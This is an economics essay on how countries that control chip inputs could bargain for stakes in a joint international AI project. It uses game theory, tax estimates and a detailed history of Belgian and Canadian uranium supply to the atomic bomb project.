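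Tax brings in more. South Korea's top rate on company profits is 27.5% in 2026, including local tax. At that rate, the operating profits of SK hynix and Samsung's chip division would yield about 52 trillion won for the quarter. Four such quarters would bring in over 200 trillion won, compared with a central government budget of about 728 trillion for 2026. This estimate is an upper limit, because both companies can claim large tax credits for new factories and research. Taxable profit may also be much smaller than operating profit. SK hynix's net profit was only 39.8 trillion won, according to MarketWatch, and tax alone cannot explain such a large drop from its operating profit.

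Employees also get a share. In 2025 SK hynix agreed with its unions to set aside 10% of each year's operating profit for bonuses. For this quarter, that would be about 8 trillion won. The government collects income tax on the bonuses, at a top national rate of 45%.

Taiwan's corporate tax rate is 20%, so the tax on TSMC's operating profit for the quarter would be at most NT$175 billion. The Netherlands has a general rate of 25.8% but taxes profits from innovation at 9%. ASML's overall rate was about 17% in 2025, according to Quartr. At that rate, the tax on €5.3 billion is €0.9 billion for the quarter, and some of it goes to other countries, so the Dutch treasury earns very little from the machine that gives the Netherlands its veto.

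If a government only wanted more money, it could raise taxes without US approval. In 2022 the European Union told its members to take at least 33% of fossil-fuel companies' profits above 120% of their recent average, and the Netherlands did so. South Korea could raise a large sum with a similar tax on chip profits. But companies might respond by building their next factories elsewhere, and the tax could not reach the profits of Nvidia or of the American companies that develop AI.

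Foreign ownership also reduces South Korea's loss from an embargo. For every 100 won of SK hynix's profit that an embargo destroyed, the government would lose up to 27.5 won in tax, and foreign and South Korean shareholders would lose about 36 won each as a group. The country's loss would be about a third smaller than the company's. This makes the threat slightly more credible, but it doesn't help the executives, who answer to all the shareholders.

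Companies and governments can also disagree when there is no crisis. TSMC's factories in Arizona please its American customers and protect its business if there is a war. They also weaken Taiwan's claim on a joint project, but TSMC's shareholders have no reason to care about that.

### Asking to be paid twice

Suppose a project would be worth 100 if every member supplied its input at cost, but South Korea's companies charge the project 30 above cost for memory. That leaves 70, and an equal split gives each of the five countries 14, so South Korea and its companies would have 44 between them. The other four governments would point out that 30 is already more than the 20 due to a veto player, and might offer South Korea no further share.

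At the full tax rate, the South Korean government gets about 8 of the 30, South Korean shareholders get 11 and foreign shareholders get the other 11. Whether South Korea has already received its 20 depends on whether one counts the companies' full 30, the 19 that goes to the government and South Korean shareholders, or only the government's 8, as the finance minister would.

A better reply is that if SK hynix and Samsung could have sold the same memory to someone else at the same price, South Korea gains nothing from the project buying it. The 30 is then part of what South Korea would have had anyway, and the surplus is only 70. This is correct for a small project during a shortage. It is much weaker for a project as large as today's AI industry, because the industry's own demand made memory so expensive, and no other buyers would pay those prices for so much of it. The larger the project,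 the more reason its other members have to insist on cheap memory or to deduct the companies' profits from South Korea's share.

This argument is weaker against the Netherlands. ASML collects only a small share of what its machines are worth, so the Dutch government could fairly say that most of their value has not been paid for. The other countries in the project might answer that ASML chose to charge so little.

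Governments could still want things that chip companies' profits can't buy. A profitable company can pay for computing power, but no customer could have paid Anthropic to keep its two suspended models running in June 2026. Only an agreement between governments could provide guaranteed access, a vote on how the project used its models, or a promise to defend Taiwan.

A lasting share of the project would also protect a country against the end of the chip boom. SK hynix's shares trade at only 3.1 times the profit that analysts expect for 2027, according to MarketWatch. At a discount rate of 10%, a company would be worth that much if it earned this profit every year for just under four years and then nothing. Investors may be too gloomy, and South Korean shares have long been cheap for other reasons. But four years is close to the three years it might take to replace South Korean memory. A stake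 in the project could keep paying South Korea after Micron and CXMT had brought the price of memory back down.

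## How does controlling an input compare with contributing capital?

A country that controls none of the chip inputs could still offer to pay for a joint AI project, but it would be easier to replace than the Netherlands, the only country that sells EUV machines. Although the project could build nothing without money, several countries could provide it. Norway, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, all have state investment funds large enough to build many data centres.

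### One financier or three

Suppose that the five countries in the example are all indispensable, and that the project also needs a financier. Norway and two other countries could each provide all the money. Norway completes the project only if it joins after all five indispensable countries and before the other two financiers. The five can join in 5! = 120 orders and the other two financiers in 2, so Norway completes the project in 240 of the 8! = 40,320 orders in which the eight countries could join. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.6% of the surplus.

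With k veto players and m interchangeable financiers, a given financier completes the project in k! × (m − 1)! of the (k + m)! orders. There are m of them, so together they get

m × k! (m − 1)! / (k + m)! = k! m! / (k + m)!

of the total, and the veto players divide the rest equally.

| Countries that could each fund the project alone | Each financier gets | All financiers get | Each of the five veto players gets |
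|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 19.6 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 20.0 |

A sole financier is a sixth veto player with a 16.7 percent share, but a single rival cuts that share to 2.4 percent. In the core, competing financiers get nothing, because the five countries that control the inputs could always turn to another financier.

Outside financiers also get nothing, even under the Shapley value, if one of the veto players can fund the project alone. The United States probably could. South Korea has a lot of money too, though its companies hold it rather than its government. *Samsung, SK Hynix Cash Hits $223B* (Lee, 2026) puts the two chipmakers' cash at more than 329 trillion won. If South Korea provided both the memory and the money, it would still get only 20, because a player that already has a veto gains nothing from making a second essential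 contribution.

The financiers get much more if the project needs all of their money. If there are three financiers, each can then veto the project, as can each of the original five players, so all eight get 12.5% each and the financiers get 37.5% in total. If any two of the three financiers would be enough, each financier gets 3.6% and each of the original five gets 17.9%. A financier's claim therefore depends on how much spare money there is in the world compared with what the project costs.

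Capital seems to be plentiful. Anthropic (2026) sold $93.5 billion of shares in its stock market listing in November (1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including those bought by the underwriters). Seven of its suppliers invested another $26 billion at the same time. A joint project of that size could presumably find several willing financiers. One that cost ten times as much might not, particularly after a fall in AI shares like the one that month.

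### Repayment and surplus

A financier expects to recover its money, with a return, before the parties divide any gains. Suppose a project costs 300 to build and earns 430 a year later. If the financier could have earned 10% elsewhere, it needs 330 to be no worse off, which leaves a surplus of 100. A sole financier would get 330 plus 16.7 of the surplus. One with two equal rivals would get almost none of the surplus, but its 330 would still be more than three-quarters of what the project earns.

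Risk makes it harder to tell a normal return on capital from a gain won by bargaining. If the same project had an even chance of failing and paying nothing, the financier would need 660 when it succeeded to earn 10% on average. That is more than double the money it put in, but the extra would be normal compensation for the risk and not evidence of bargaining power.

For the same reason, a shareholding differs from the shares in the five-country example. An investor that buys 13% of a company at the market price pays about what the stake is worth. A chokepoint state that received 13% of a project for agreeing to keep its exports flowing would pay nothing for that share and would still collect the normal price for the exports.

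### Once the money is spent

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how a host government tends to gain bargaining power after a foreign company invests in a mine. The government offers generous terms at first because it needs the company to invest. Once the mine is running, the company cannot move it, so the government can raise taxes, demand a stake or seize the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Chile nationalised its large American-owned copper mines the same year. It deducted so much from the main companies' compensation for past "excess profits" that they were at first due nothing for most of the mines.

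A financier of a joint AI project could face the same kind of hold-up. Suppose a sole financier spends 60 on data centres and the finished project is worth 160, leaving a surplus of 100, as before. Once the money is spent, the other five no longer need the financier. If no contract protects it, they can divide the 160 among themselves, and the financier loses its 60.

Legal ownership of the data centres would reduce the financier's loss but not eliminate it. The financier could then shut the others out, so it would be one of six veto players dividing 160. It would get 26.7 and still lose 33.3. If it could rent the buildings to other customers for 50, it would get that 50 plus a sixth of the remaining 110, for a total of 68.3 and a profit of 8.3. An investor in ordinary data centres in Texas is therefore much safer than one in a facility that only the project can use.

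A financier that foresees a loss doesn't invest, and then nobody gets any of the 100. Investors who do go ahead usually insist on protection. The economist Paul Joskow found in 1987 that American power stations built beside a coal mine, which depended heavily on that one supplier, signed much longer contracts than other stations did. When no contract is credible, the investor may pay for an expensive alternative that it controls, as Russia had reason to do with Nord Stream.

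Paying in instalments also lets an investor keep some leverage. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI, but the total would have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise its corporate structure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the reorganisation that October. By October 2026 SoftBank had paid everything it had promised, including a further $30 billion it had committed later, so it had no instalments left to withhold.

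A chokepoint state is in a better position than an investor because it delivers its input year after year. If the project broke its promises in the third year, the Dutch government could hold back the machines for the fourth. It keeps this power until a substitute becomes available or the project stops expanding. Investors in AI have a little of the same advantage, since processors become outdated within a few years and laboratories keep needing more money, but each time the existing investors have to compete with new ones.

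### Who should own the data centres

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, ask how ownership could reduce hold-up. They define ownership of an asset as the right to exclude others from it, rather than a right to its profits. Their example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and a rich customer. The chef can learn a cuisine worth 240 to the customer at a cost of 100. The customer is indispensable, but the chef and the customer could easily replace the skipper.

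If the skipper owns the yacht, a chef who spends 100 learning a cuisine must then bargain with both the skipper and the customer over the 240 it adds. A three-way split gives the chef 80, which is less than the training cost, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the customer and gets 120, which is enough to justify the training. Suppose the skipper could also add 240 by spending 100 on learning the history of the local islands. Both crew members invest if the customer owns the yacht, but only one does if either of them owns it. The best owner may therefore be someone who makes no investment.

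Hart and Moore generalise this with the Shapley value. They conclude that anyone indispensable to an asset should own it, and that no more than one party should have a veto over it. In the AI project, a replaceable financier is in the skipper's position. It should get a claim on the profits rather than control of the data centres, because control would give it a veto and make every other member's investments less rewarding.

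Their theory gives less guidance on choosing among the five countries. Hart and Moore find that when everybody is indispensable to every asset, it makes no difference who owns what, and members still invest too little. If extra capacity at ASML cost the Netherlands 5 and added 20 to the project's value, the Dutch would get only a fifth of the 20, or 4. They would refuse, and the project would forgo a net gain of 15. They would agree if each of the five countries paid 1 towards the cost in advance.

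The model covers investments in people's skills, which limits how well it applies to a joint AI project. Hart and Moore note that joint ownership may be better when the members are building a physical asset together, as they would be with a data centre. Another limit is that the model relies on the Shapley value to describe how people bargain, although VoxEU notes that economists have no perfect alternative.

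Companies can also remedy this by buying the supplier. *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* summarises the economist Oliver Williamson's view that a supplier is less likely to hold up a buyer once it works for that buyer. A joint project could buy shares in ASML, but not the Dutch government's right to refuse an export licence. The closest it could come is to give the Netherlands a stake that the country would lose by refusing a licence.

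### What investors in AI laboratories have paid

Of the companies from the four chokepoint states, SoftBank has made the largest of these investments. Over several years it has paid $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). The stake does not bring control, because OpenAI's non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors when OpenAI reorganised. SoftBank values its holding at $99.6 billion and has a $10 billion loan with safeguards tied to the shares, according to Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (2026). On 20 November 2026, EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off* (2026) reported that SoftBank's own shares had fallen by as much as 16.58% during the day. SoftBank bought its stake with money, much of it borrowed, and Japan's mask blanks and photoresist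 played no part in the purchase.

ASML got more influence for much less money. In September 2025 it paid €1.3 billion for 11% of the French laboratory Mistral, a seat on its strategic committee and a partnership to use its models, according to Invezz's *Mistral AI secures €1.7 billion as ASML becomes top backer* (2025). A year later Samsung led a €3 billion round that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists ASML among the existing investors that took part. The new shares made up about 14% of the company, so ASML's 11% would have shrunk to about 9.4% if it had not taken part. ASML is also one of five companies that have bought several years of computing capacity from Mistral before the data centres exist, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (2026). But Mistral is worth only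 about a seventieth as much as Anthropic, where €1.3 billion would have bought ASML far less influence.

Both of South Korea's HBM makers own part of Anthropic. Samsung and SK hynix joined its $65 billion funding round in May 2026, and Anthropic named them as strategic infrastructure partners. Each reportedly invested billions of dollars (Lee, *Anthropic's record IPO*, 2026), but neither has disclosed the amount or the size of its stake. SK hynix says it wanted to build ties with a potential customer. The round valued Anthropic at $965 billion (金融界, *30亿美元浮盈之外*, 2026). The company was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed in November (The Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026), so the two chipmakers have probably made money on their stakes.

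SK hynix's sister company SK Telecom, a mobile operator that controls no essential input, has done far better. It has invested about $200 million in Anthropic since 2023, and that stake was worth around $3.75 billion after the first day of trading. SK Telecom bought its first shares when investors valued Anthropic at about $5 billion, and its return of more than 18 times its money is a reward for taking that risk early. Even so, it owns only about 0.2% of Anthropic.

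Seven suppliers, including TSMC, Micron and Nvidia, invested in Anthropic alongside its stock market listing, and they paid the same $83 a share as the public. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that their $26.0 billion bought 313 million shares, less than 2% of the company. Anthropic's filing describes how much of its capacity depends on a few chip and memory suppliers, most of them in East Asia (Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*). It also warns that memory could become scarcer if large customers or competitors reserve most of the capacity. If control of an essential input entitled a company to a stake on special terms, one would expect these suppliers to have received better terms than the public.

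This suggests that chip companies profit from scarcity by charging higher prices, then buy shares with the proceeds. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a company that refused to sell to Anthropic would lose a customer to its rivals, while a government could stop all of its country's suppliers from selling at once.

### The two claims compared

| | Controlling an input | Contributing capital |
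|---|---|---|
| Money | The country pays nothing extra, and its companies charge for what they supply | The investor pays before the project earns anything |
| Return | Up to 20 of the surplus in the five-country example, if the others believe in an embargo | Repayment with a normal return, plus a share of the surplus that almost disappears when financiers compete |
| Information | Orders and service data, which show how fast the project is growing | Accounts and forecasts, and more with a seat on a board or committee |
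| Votes | None unless the treaty grants them, though refusing exports can act as a veto | Whatever the shares carry; members of the satellite organisation Intelsat voted by investment |
| Durability | Until a substitute arrives | No fixed end, but new shares dilute it |
| Retaliation | Loss of trade, components or military protection | Freezing or seizure of the stake |

Capital is especially exposed to retaliation when it is held in another country. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and the bank could do little about it. A financier that had put its money into American data centres could have its investment frozen in a dispute with Washington. In the same dispute, the Dutch government would still have the next year's ASML machines in Veldhoven, although ASML would soon need more light sources from the United States.

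### Exchanging leverage for equity

AI projects tend to spend for years before they make a profit, so the chokepoint states face an obsolescing bargain too. Suppose a project needs Dutch machines for its first ten years and earns all of its profit in year 12, by which time ASML has a rival. If the Netherlands waited until then to ask for its share, it would no longer be able to withhold anything the project needed.

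The Netherlands would do much better to bargain at the start. A Dutch refusal at that point would delay the project by ten years, cutting its present value from 100 to 39 at a discount rate of 10%. If only the Dutch input is replaceable, the Netherlands' share is a fifth of the difference, or 12.3. The partners could write this into the treaty as a permanent stake, paid in year 12 and afterwards regardless of who made the machines.

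This matches the earlier Dutch figure for profits that arrive evenly over time. In that case, a permanent stake of 12.3% is worth as much as 20% for ten years and nothing after that. But partners sometimes break treaties. If h is the chance in any year that they stop honouring the stake, r is the discount rate and τ is the replacement delay, the country should ask for at least

20 × (1 − ((1 − h) / (1 + r))^τ).

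This assumes the country could withhold its input again if the treaty collapsed early. The table uses a 10% discount rate and the delays assumed earlier.

| Country | Replacement delay | Smallest acceptable stake, safe treaty | Smallest acceptable stake, 5% chance of collapse each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 10 years | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| Taiwan | 5 years | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Japan | 4 years | 6.3 | 8.9 |
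| South Korea | 3 years | 5.0 | 7.1 |

The partners can also gain from such an exchange. In an earlier example, they could reduce the Dutch share from 20 to 8 by building a substitute that nobody used. If it cost them 5, they would end up with 87 and the Netherlands with 8, and the other 5 would be wasted. If the Dutch stake were fixed, the partners would have no reason to build an unused substitute, because it wouldn't reduce that stake. Any stake between 8 and 13 would leave both sides better off than the substitute would. The partners might still want a second source in case of a fire at ASML, but it could be smaller and cheaper.

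A treaty stake may outlast the leverage that won it because the holder may be able to block its removal. Britain and France have kept their permanent seats on the UN Security Council since 1945, although both have lost most of their relative power. Amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members, so either country can block an amendment that would remove it. A joint AI project could likewise require unanimity for any change in the members' stakes. The United States could still leave and start a new project without its old partners, much as Chile's government overrode the copper companies' contracts. It would have less reason to leave if doing so also meant giving up data centres on its partners' territory.

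It also matters whether the stake is defined in dollars or in shares. The seven suppliers had promised Anthropic a fixed dollar amount, while Amazon held notes that convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares. The share price was set at $83, above the $74 midpoint of the planned range. As a result, the suppliers got 38 million fewer shares than they would have at $74, and Amazon's claim was worth $16.6 billion more. A chokepoint state that expects AI to become far more valuable should therefore ask for a percentage rather than a fixed sum. It should also ask for protection against dilution, because a project that raises new capital every year could shrink a 12% stake to almost nothing without formally breaking the treaty.

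The other members would want something in return for the Dutch stake, because otherwise the Netherlands could accept it, threaten an embargo and ask for more. The stake could grow with each year's deliveries, just as start-up employees earn their shares over time. Holding 12.3% of the project would also make the Dutch more cautious, because they would bear 12.3% of any damage their embargo did to it. That would reassure the partners, but it would also make a Dutch threat less believable if the partners later broke a promise that the treaty doesn't cover.

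These figures all assume that a refusal today would mean an embargo. If nobody yet believes a government would impose one, that government has much less to bargain with and might prefer to wait. Waiting is riskiest for South Korea, because Micron may need only three years to replace South Korean memory chips. The Netherlands can wait longer, unless its partners use the time to stockpile its machines.

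## What did Belgium and Canada get for the uranium of the atomic bomb project?

The wartime atomic bomb project is the closest historical match to a joint AI project. The United States, Britain and Canada worked on the bomb together, and the Belgian Congo supplied most of the uranium. In return, Belgium received an ordinary commercial price, some tax revenue and, about ten years later, help building reactors. Canada had a seat on the committee that oversaw the project and Belgium never did, although Canada supplied only about a sixth as much uranium.

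### Where the uranium came from

By the end of 1946, the Manhattan Project had acquired about 10,000 short tons of uranium oxide. About 68% came from the Congo, 13% from the Colorado Plateau in the United States and 11% from Canada. The rest came from smaller sources, including stocks that Allied troops found in Europe.

All the Congolese ore came from one mine, Shinkolobwe, which belonged to the Belgian company Union Minière du Haut Katanga. The ore was about 65% uranium oxide, while most miners thought 0.03% was good. But hardly anybody wanted uranium before the war, and the company closed the mine in 1937 with thirty years' supply on hand. In 1940 its director, Edgar Sengier, shipped about 1,250 tons of ore to New York in case the Germans took over the Congo. It sat in a warehouse on Staten Island for almost two years.

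In September 1942 an American colonel, Kenneth Nichols, agreed to buy the ore in a single meeting and wrote the terms on a legal pad in eight sentences. The price was $1.60 per pound of oxide, of which Union Minière received $1 and a Canadian refinery 60 cents. Oxide had sold for $2.05 a year earlier, mostly to makers of ceramic glazes. The low price makes sense because, without a deal, Union Minière would have had a huge stock and few customers. Villa recounts in *Alliance Politics and Atomic Collaboration, 1941-1943* that the company had been pressing the Americans to take its ore since April.

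Belgium had less of a veto than its 68% share suggests. The project's planners initially wanted 1,700 tons of oxide, and roughly 800 tons were already in the drums on Staten Island, so a Belgian refusal could have stopped only the ore still in Africa. The other sources together delivered about 3,200 tons by the end of 1946, nearly twice the original target, though some of this probably came too late for the bombs of 1945. The Congo's ore therefore mainly saved time, which was extremely valuable in a war against a country that might be building the same weapon.

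Canada's leaders thought they had a strong bargaining position. C. D. Howe, the minister of munitions, told colleagues in January 1944 that Canada was the world's main source of uranium. Villa shows that he was wrong. Even if the Americans had pursued every route to the bomb at once, they would have needed 4,404 tons by February 1945, and they could get 4,518 from the Congo and their own mines. As long as Congolese ore kept arriving, the replacement factor for Canadian ore was 1, so Canada was useful mainly as insurance against losing that supply.

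### A single buyer

In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium around the world, chaired by General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Britain had its own atomic programme and had asked Union Minière about buying ore in 1939, so it might have bid against the Americans if the two governments had not bought jointly. They gained from buying jointly just as two interchangeable memory suppliers would gain from merging. In the simplest model, the pair's combined share rises from a third to half.

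A Soviet offer to buy uranium ore would have helped Belgium, even if Belgium had rejected it. Kirk writes in *The Ambassador in Belgium (Kirk) to the Under Secretary of State (Acheson)* that the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak was amazed that the Russians never tried to buy any.

### The agreement of September 1944

Spaak was foreign minister when the three governments reached their uranium agreement, about three weeks after Allied troops had liberated Brussels. The text is attached to his letter of 26 September, *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (1944). Its main terms were:

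- Union Minière would sell the Trust ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of oxide, and the buyers would help it obtain what it needed to reopen the mine.
- The United States and Britain would have first refusal on all the Congo's uranium and thorium until that contract was complete and for ten years afterwards. Belgium could keep reasonable amounts for research and for industrial uses other than energy.
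- If the two governments decided to use the ore for commercial energy, they would let Belgium take part "on equitable terms". This was article 9(a).
- Belgium would not use the ore for energy itself without their agreement.
- All three would keep the agreement secret.

The agreement defined the buyers' rights by weight and number of years, but it set no percentage or date for Belgium's right to a part in atomic energy and named no arbitrator. Belgium's right took effect only if the other two governments made a particular decision, and it covered only ore obtained under the agreement. By the time large nuclear power stations opened in the second half of the 1950s, much of that ore had gone into the weapons programme.

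At the 1945 price of $1.45 a pound, the 3.44 million pounds were worth about $5 million. The American government had paid roughly $19 million for all its Congolese uranium by the end of 1946, about 1% of the Manhattan Project's cost. The input's share of the cost is a poor measure of how much the project needed it, as with EUV machines.

### Belgium asks for its share

Spaak, by then prime minister, raised article 9(a) in May 1947. In a memorandum that the American ambassador forwarded to Washington, Spaak asked the Americans and British how they would carry out their promise, which he called "of paramount importance for Belgium" (Kirk, 1947, *The Ambassador in Belgium (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*). He also asked whether there were serious objections to publishing the agreement.

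But in 1946 the US Congress had passed the McMahon Act, which severely restricted the sharing of atomic information. Few members of Congress knew about the wartime agreements. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Gullion, 1947) records a discussion of the problem between Ambassador Kirk and the US Atomic Energy Commission in June 1947. Spaak had told Kirk it was unfortunate that the act conflicted with the "treaty". The commissioners replied that industrial atomic power was still a long way off. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, added that power plants would need much the same technology as bombs, but thought it better not to dwell on this with Spaak. Someone suggested sending Belgium radioactive isotopes as a goodwill gesture.

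Kirk also assured the commissioners that Belgium would honour the contract and not interfere with deliveries. The commissioners therefore had no reason to fear an embargo, just as American officials did not fear one from the Netherlands in 2023.

Secrecy made it even harder for Belgium to apply pressure. In August 1949 Prime Minister Gaston Eyskens told parliament that no secret treaty obliged Belgium to supply uranium to any foreign country. A month later the foreign minister, Paul van Zeeland, visited the US State Department to review the text of the agreement. Arneson's *Memorandum of Conversation* describes van Zeeland and his ambassador discussing how to translate "agreement" into French. They concluded that it was an *accord* and not a treaty, so Eyskens's statement was technically true. But the government had just denied having such a deal, so it could hardly complain in public about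 the terms.

President Truman had announced the first Soviet atomic test a few days before this visit. Van Zeeland said the news put the matter in a different light, and asked for talks on Belgium's promised part in atomic energy and on the first refusal. He assured the Americans that Belgium would propose nothing that endangered security, though he might have demanded much more, since they were about to want more uranium. He wondered whether a research reactor might be safer in the Congo than in Belgium, or whether Belgian scientists could join part of the American reactor programme.

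### The dispute over the uranium tax

By 1951 the talks were mainly about money. In April, the U.S. State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom* set out the buyers' case. The two governments were paying $3.40 a pound, soon to be $3.90, and expected to buy about 20 million pounds over four years. The existing export tax of 90 cents a pound would raise $18 million on those purchases. The two governments offered another $8 million, or 40 cents a pound, towards a Belgian atomic energy programme, but refused to pay for social programmes or military defences in the Congo.

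They argued that uranium had no world market, so the only fair basis for its price was the cost of production. They also argued that Belgium had already benefited, because American atomic weapons protected it and the Americans had spent billions of dollars on them.

The Belgians replied in June, in the U.S. State Department's *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium*. They said that a price based on costs made sense only for materials that were plentiful or easy to replace, while the Congo's uranium had no substitute and the deposit might be exhausted by the end of the contracts. They also cited Union Minière's estimate that the Americans were paying $2 to $2.50 a pound more for ore from Colorado.

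If that estimate was right, buying 20 million pounds from the Congo instead of Colorado saved the buyers $40–50 million. An equal split would have given Belgium and the Congo another $20–25 million, while the $8 million offer was 16–20% of the saving. The $40–50 million figure probably understates the value of Congolese ore, because Colorado's mines could not have supplied another 20 million pounds quickly at the same price.

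The argument about protection is harder to assess. Pierre Ryckmans, a former governor-general of the Congo who led the Belgian side, accepted that the weapons protected the Congo, but pointed out that they also protected British and French colonies in Africa that had supplied no uranium. Belgium would have had much of this protection without selling any ore, so it was hardly a payment for the ore. But the mine itself also needed protection. In January 1951 the American defence secretary sent recommendations on guarding the mine and the route to the United States (Marshall 1951, *Security of the Uranium Ore Mining Area in the Belgian Congo*). Belgium might have needed foreign help to defend the mine, so it was in a poor position to threaten to close it.

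The colonial government could raise its uranium tax without American permission. It introduced the tax in 1947 at 60 francs a kilogram and raised it to 85 francs in 1948. But the contracts required Union Minière to bear any taxes, so the money came from its shareholders. To collect more from the buyers, Belgium needed them to accept a higher price. The Belgians said they would have included a tax in the 1944 price but had left it out to avoid revealing how important uranium was.

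The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of Anglo-American-Belgian Representatives at the Department of State* (1951) report that the American negotiator Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, preferred that Belgium impose a tax without asking the United States to agree to it. He thought Congress would provide the money more readily if he could present the tax as already settled, leaving the United States no choice but to pay.

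The three governments settled the matter in a memorandum of understanding, which the US State Department's *Index* dates to 18 July 1951. It provided more revenue for the Congo and technical help for Belgium, according to the minutes in which the US Atomic Energy Commission approved it. The minutes don't give the amount of extra revenue, but it was presumably more than the $8 million that had failed to satisfy the Belgians. In their June reply, the Belgians had argued that even an extra 200 francs a kilogram would leave Congolese ore cheaper than Colorado's. That increase would have brought in about $36 million, and the settlement was probably well below that.

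### The Congolese

The people of the Congo, whom Belgium ruled as colonial subjects, had no say in any of this. Only Ryckmans represented them at the June 1951 meeting. He said the Congo's government would have to account to its people for a resource that would one day run out, and that the additional tax revenue would go to the Congo's treasury, not Belgium's.

But the Congo's government would then make some of the money available for atomic research in Belgium. Ryckmans argued that this research would benefit the Congo by making uranium more valuable. Sir Christopher Steel, for Britain, replied that by this reasoning American and British research benefited the Congo too. Belgium's concern for the Congo was also partly tactical. In its June reply, Belgium warned that if a settlement ignored the Congo, hostile propagandists would call it economic imperialism.

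When the Congo became independent in June 1960, it inherited a small research reactor that had started up in Léopoldville the year before. Belgium kept a national nuclear research centre and a growing nuclear industry.

### Reactors in the 1950s

Belgium got its best terms in 1955, as the period of first refusal neared its end. Under the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement for Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955), Britain would share the information needed to build power reactors and sell Belgium enriched uranium if supplies allowed. Belgian staff could also work on the two reactors under construction at Calder Hall, which became one of the world's first large nuclear power stations.

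In return, the buyers' option fell to 90% of Belgian and Congolese production in 1956 and 1957, and to 75% from 1958 to 1960. Belgium also got the right to buy back as much uranium as it sold to Britain under the agreement. It could use this right only if production had fallen by 80% and either the American and British stockpiles had been demilitarised or the two countries' civilian needs were fully covered.

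With this help, Belgium started up Western Europe's first pressurised-water power reactor in 1962, a type that later became the most common in the world. But by 1955 the United States was offering reactor technology to many friendly countries, including some with no uranium to sell, under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Belgium's reward for supplying the ore was therefore at most better and earlier access than those countries had.

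Its ore had also become easier to replace. High guaranteed prices had sent prospectors across the American West, and South African gold mines had begun to extract uranium from their waste. The Atomic Energy Commission expected about 4,500 tons from American mines and 11,350 tons from abroad in the year to June 1956. If the Congo was producing the 2,500 tons a year that the buyers had forecast in 1951, it could have supplied at most a sixth of the total, down from two-thirds ten years earlier.

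### What Canada and Britain got

In the Quebec Agreement, signed in August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to combine their countries' work on the bomb and not to use it against anyone without each other's consent. In July 1945, Britain consented to bombing Japan. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian oversaw the joint work.

Canada owed its seat only partly to its uranium. Villa quotes two historians who describe the ore as "a limited ticket of admission". In December 1942, an American panel recommended sharing less information with Britain, even though its members could not judge whether this would endanger supplies from Canada. The United States and Britain had other reasons to want Canada involved. The Americans hoped for its support on the control of atomic energy after the war, and the British needed somewhere to send a team of reactor scientists.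 That team's work in Montreal led to the first reactor outside the United States, which started up in Ontario in September 1945.

Canada also had a plant for making heavy water, which some reactors need. The United States was paying about $2.8 million to equip it. During the dispute over information, a British official urged Canada to seize the plant, but Howe did not. According to Villa, this was because Canada could not have forced the Americans to hand over the patents and designs needed to run it. The Netherlands has a similar problem with ASML, whose light source is American.

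In return for its part in the project, Britain let the United States set the terms for sharing commercial benefits after the war. Arneson quotes this clause of the Quebec Agreement in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. The clause's justification was that the United States bore the "heavy burden of production", so the United States used its spending on the factories to claim the commercial gains.

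Britain did have a claim on the Congo's ore. From the spring of 1946 it was entitled to half of what the Trust bought, but by late 1947 the Americans wanted more than half. American senators were also angry to learn that Britain had a say over the use of the bomb. In January 1948 Britain gave up that say and let the United States have all the Congolese ore for 1948 and 1949. In exchange, the Americans agreed to share information in nine areas, including, according to the U.S. State Department (1949), the design of reactors "in which the power generated is not wasted".

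Britain traded Belgian ore for the kind of information that Belgium had been requesting since 1947. Belgium couldn't make the same trade because it had promised the ore to the Trust in 1944. The exchange was less useful than Britain had hoped, and Britain developed its own bomb largely alone.

| | Belgium | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the Manhattan Project's uranium by the end of 1946 | about 68%, from the Congo | about 11% | none of its own |
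| Seats on the Combined Policy Committee | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Right to refuse use of the bomb | none | none | 1943 to 1948 |
| Access to reactor technology | mainly from the mid-1950s | from 1943, through joint work in Montreal | through joint work in wartime, limited from 1946 |

Belgium and Canada did not get votes or information in proportion to their uranium. Scientific ability and political usefulness mattered more, and so did taking part in the 1943 negotiations, when Belgium was under German occupation.

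### How far the comparison with chips goes

Belgium relied on its main customer for protection, and nobody expected it to stop deliveries. A Dutch or Taiwanese negotiator would recognize both weaknesses. The McMahon Act also shows that if the United States promised its partners access to a joint project's models, a later Congress could restrict that access by law. Congress would be less likely to do so unknowingly if the promise were in a published treaty that the Senate had approved.

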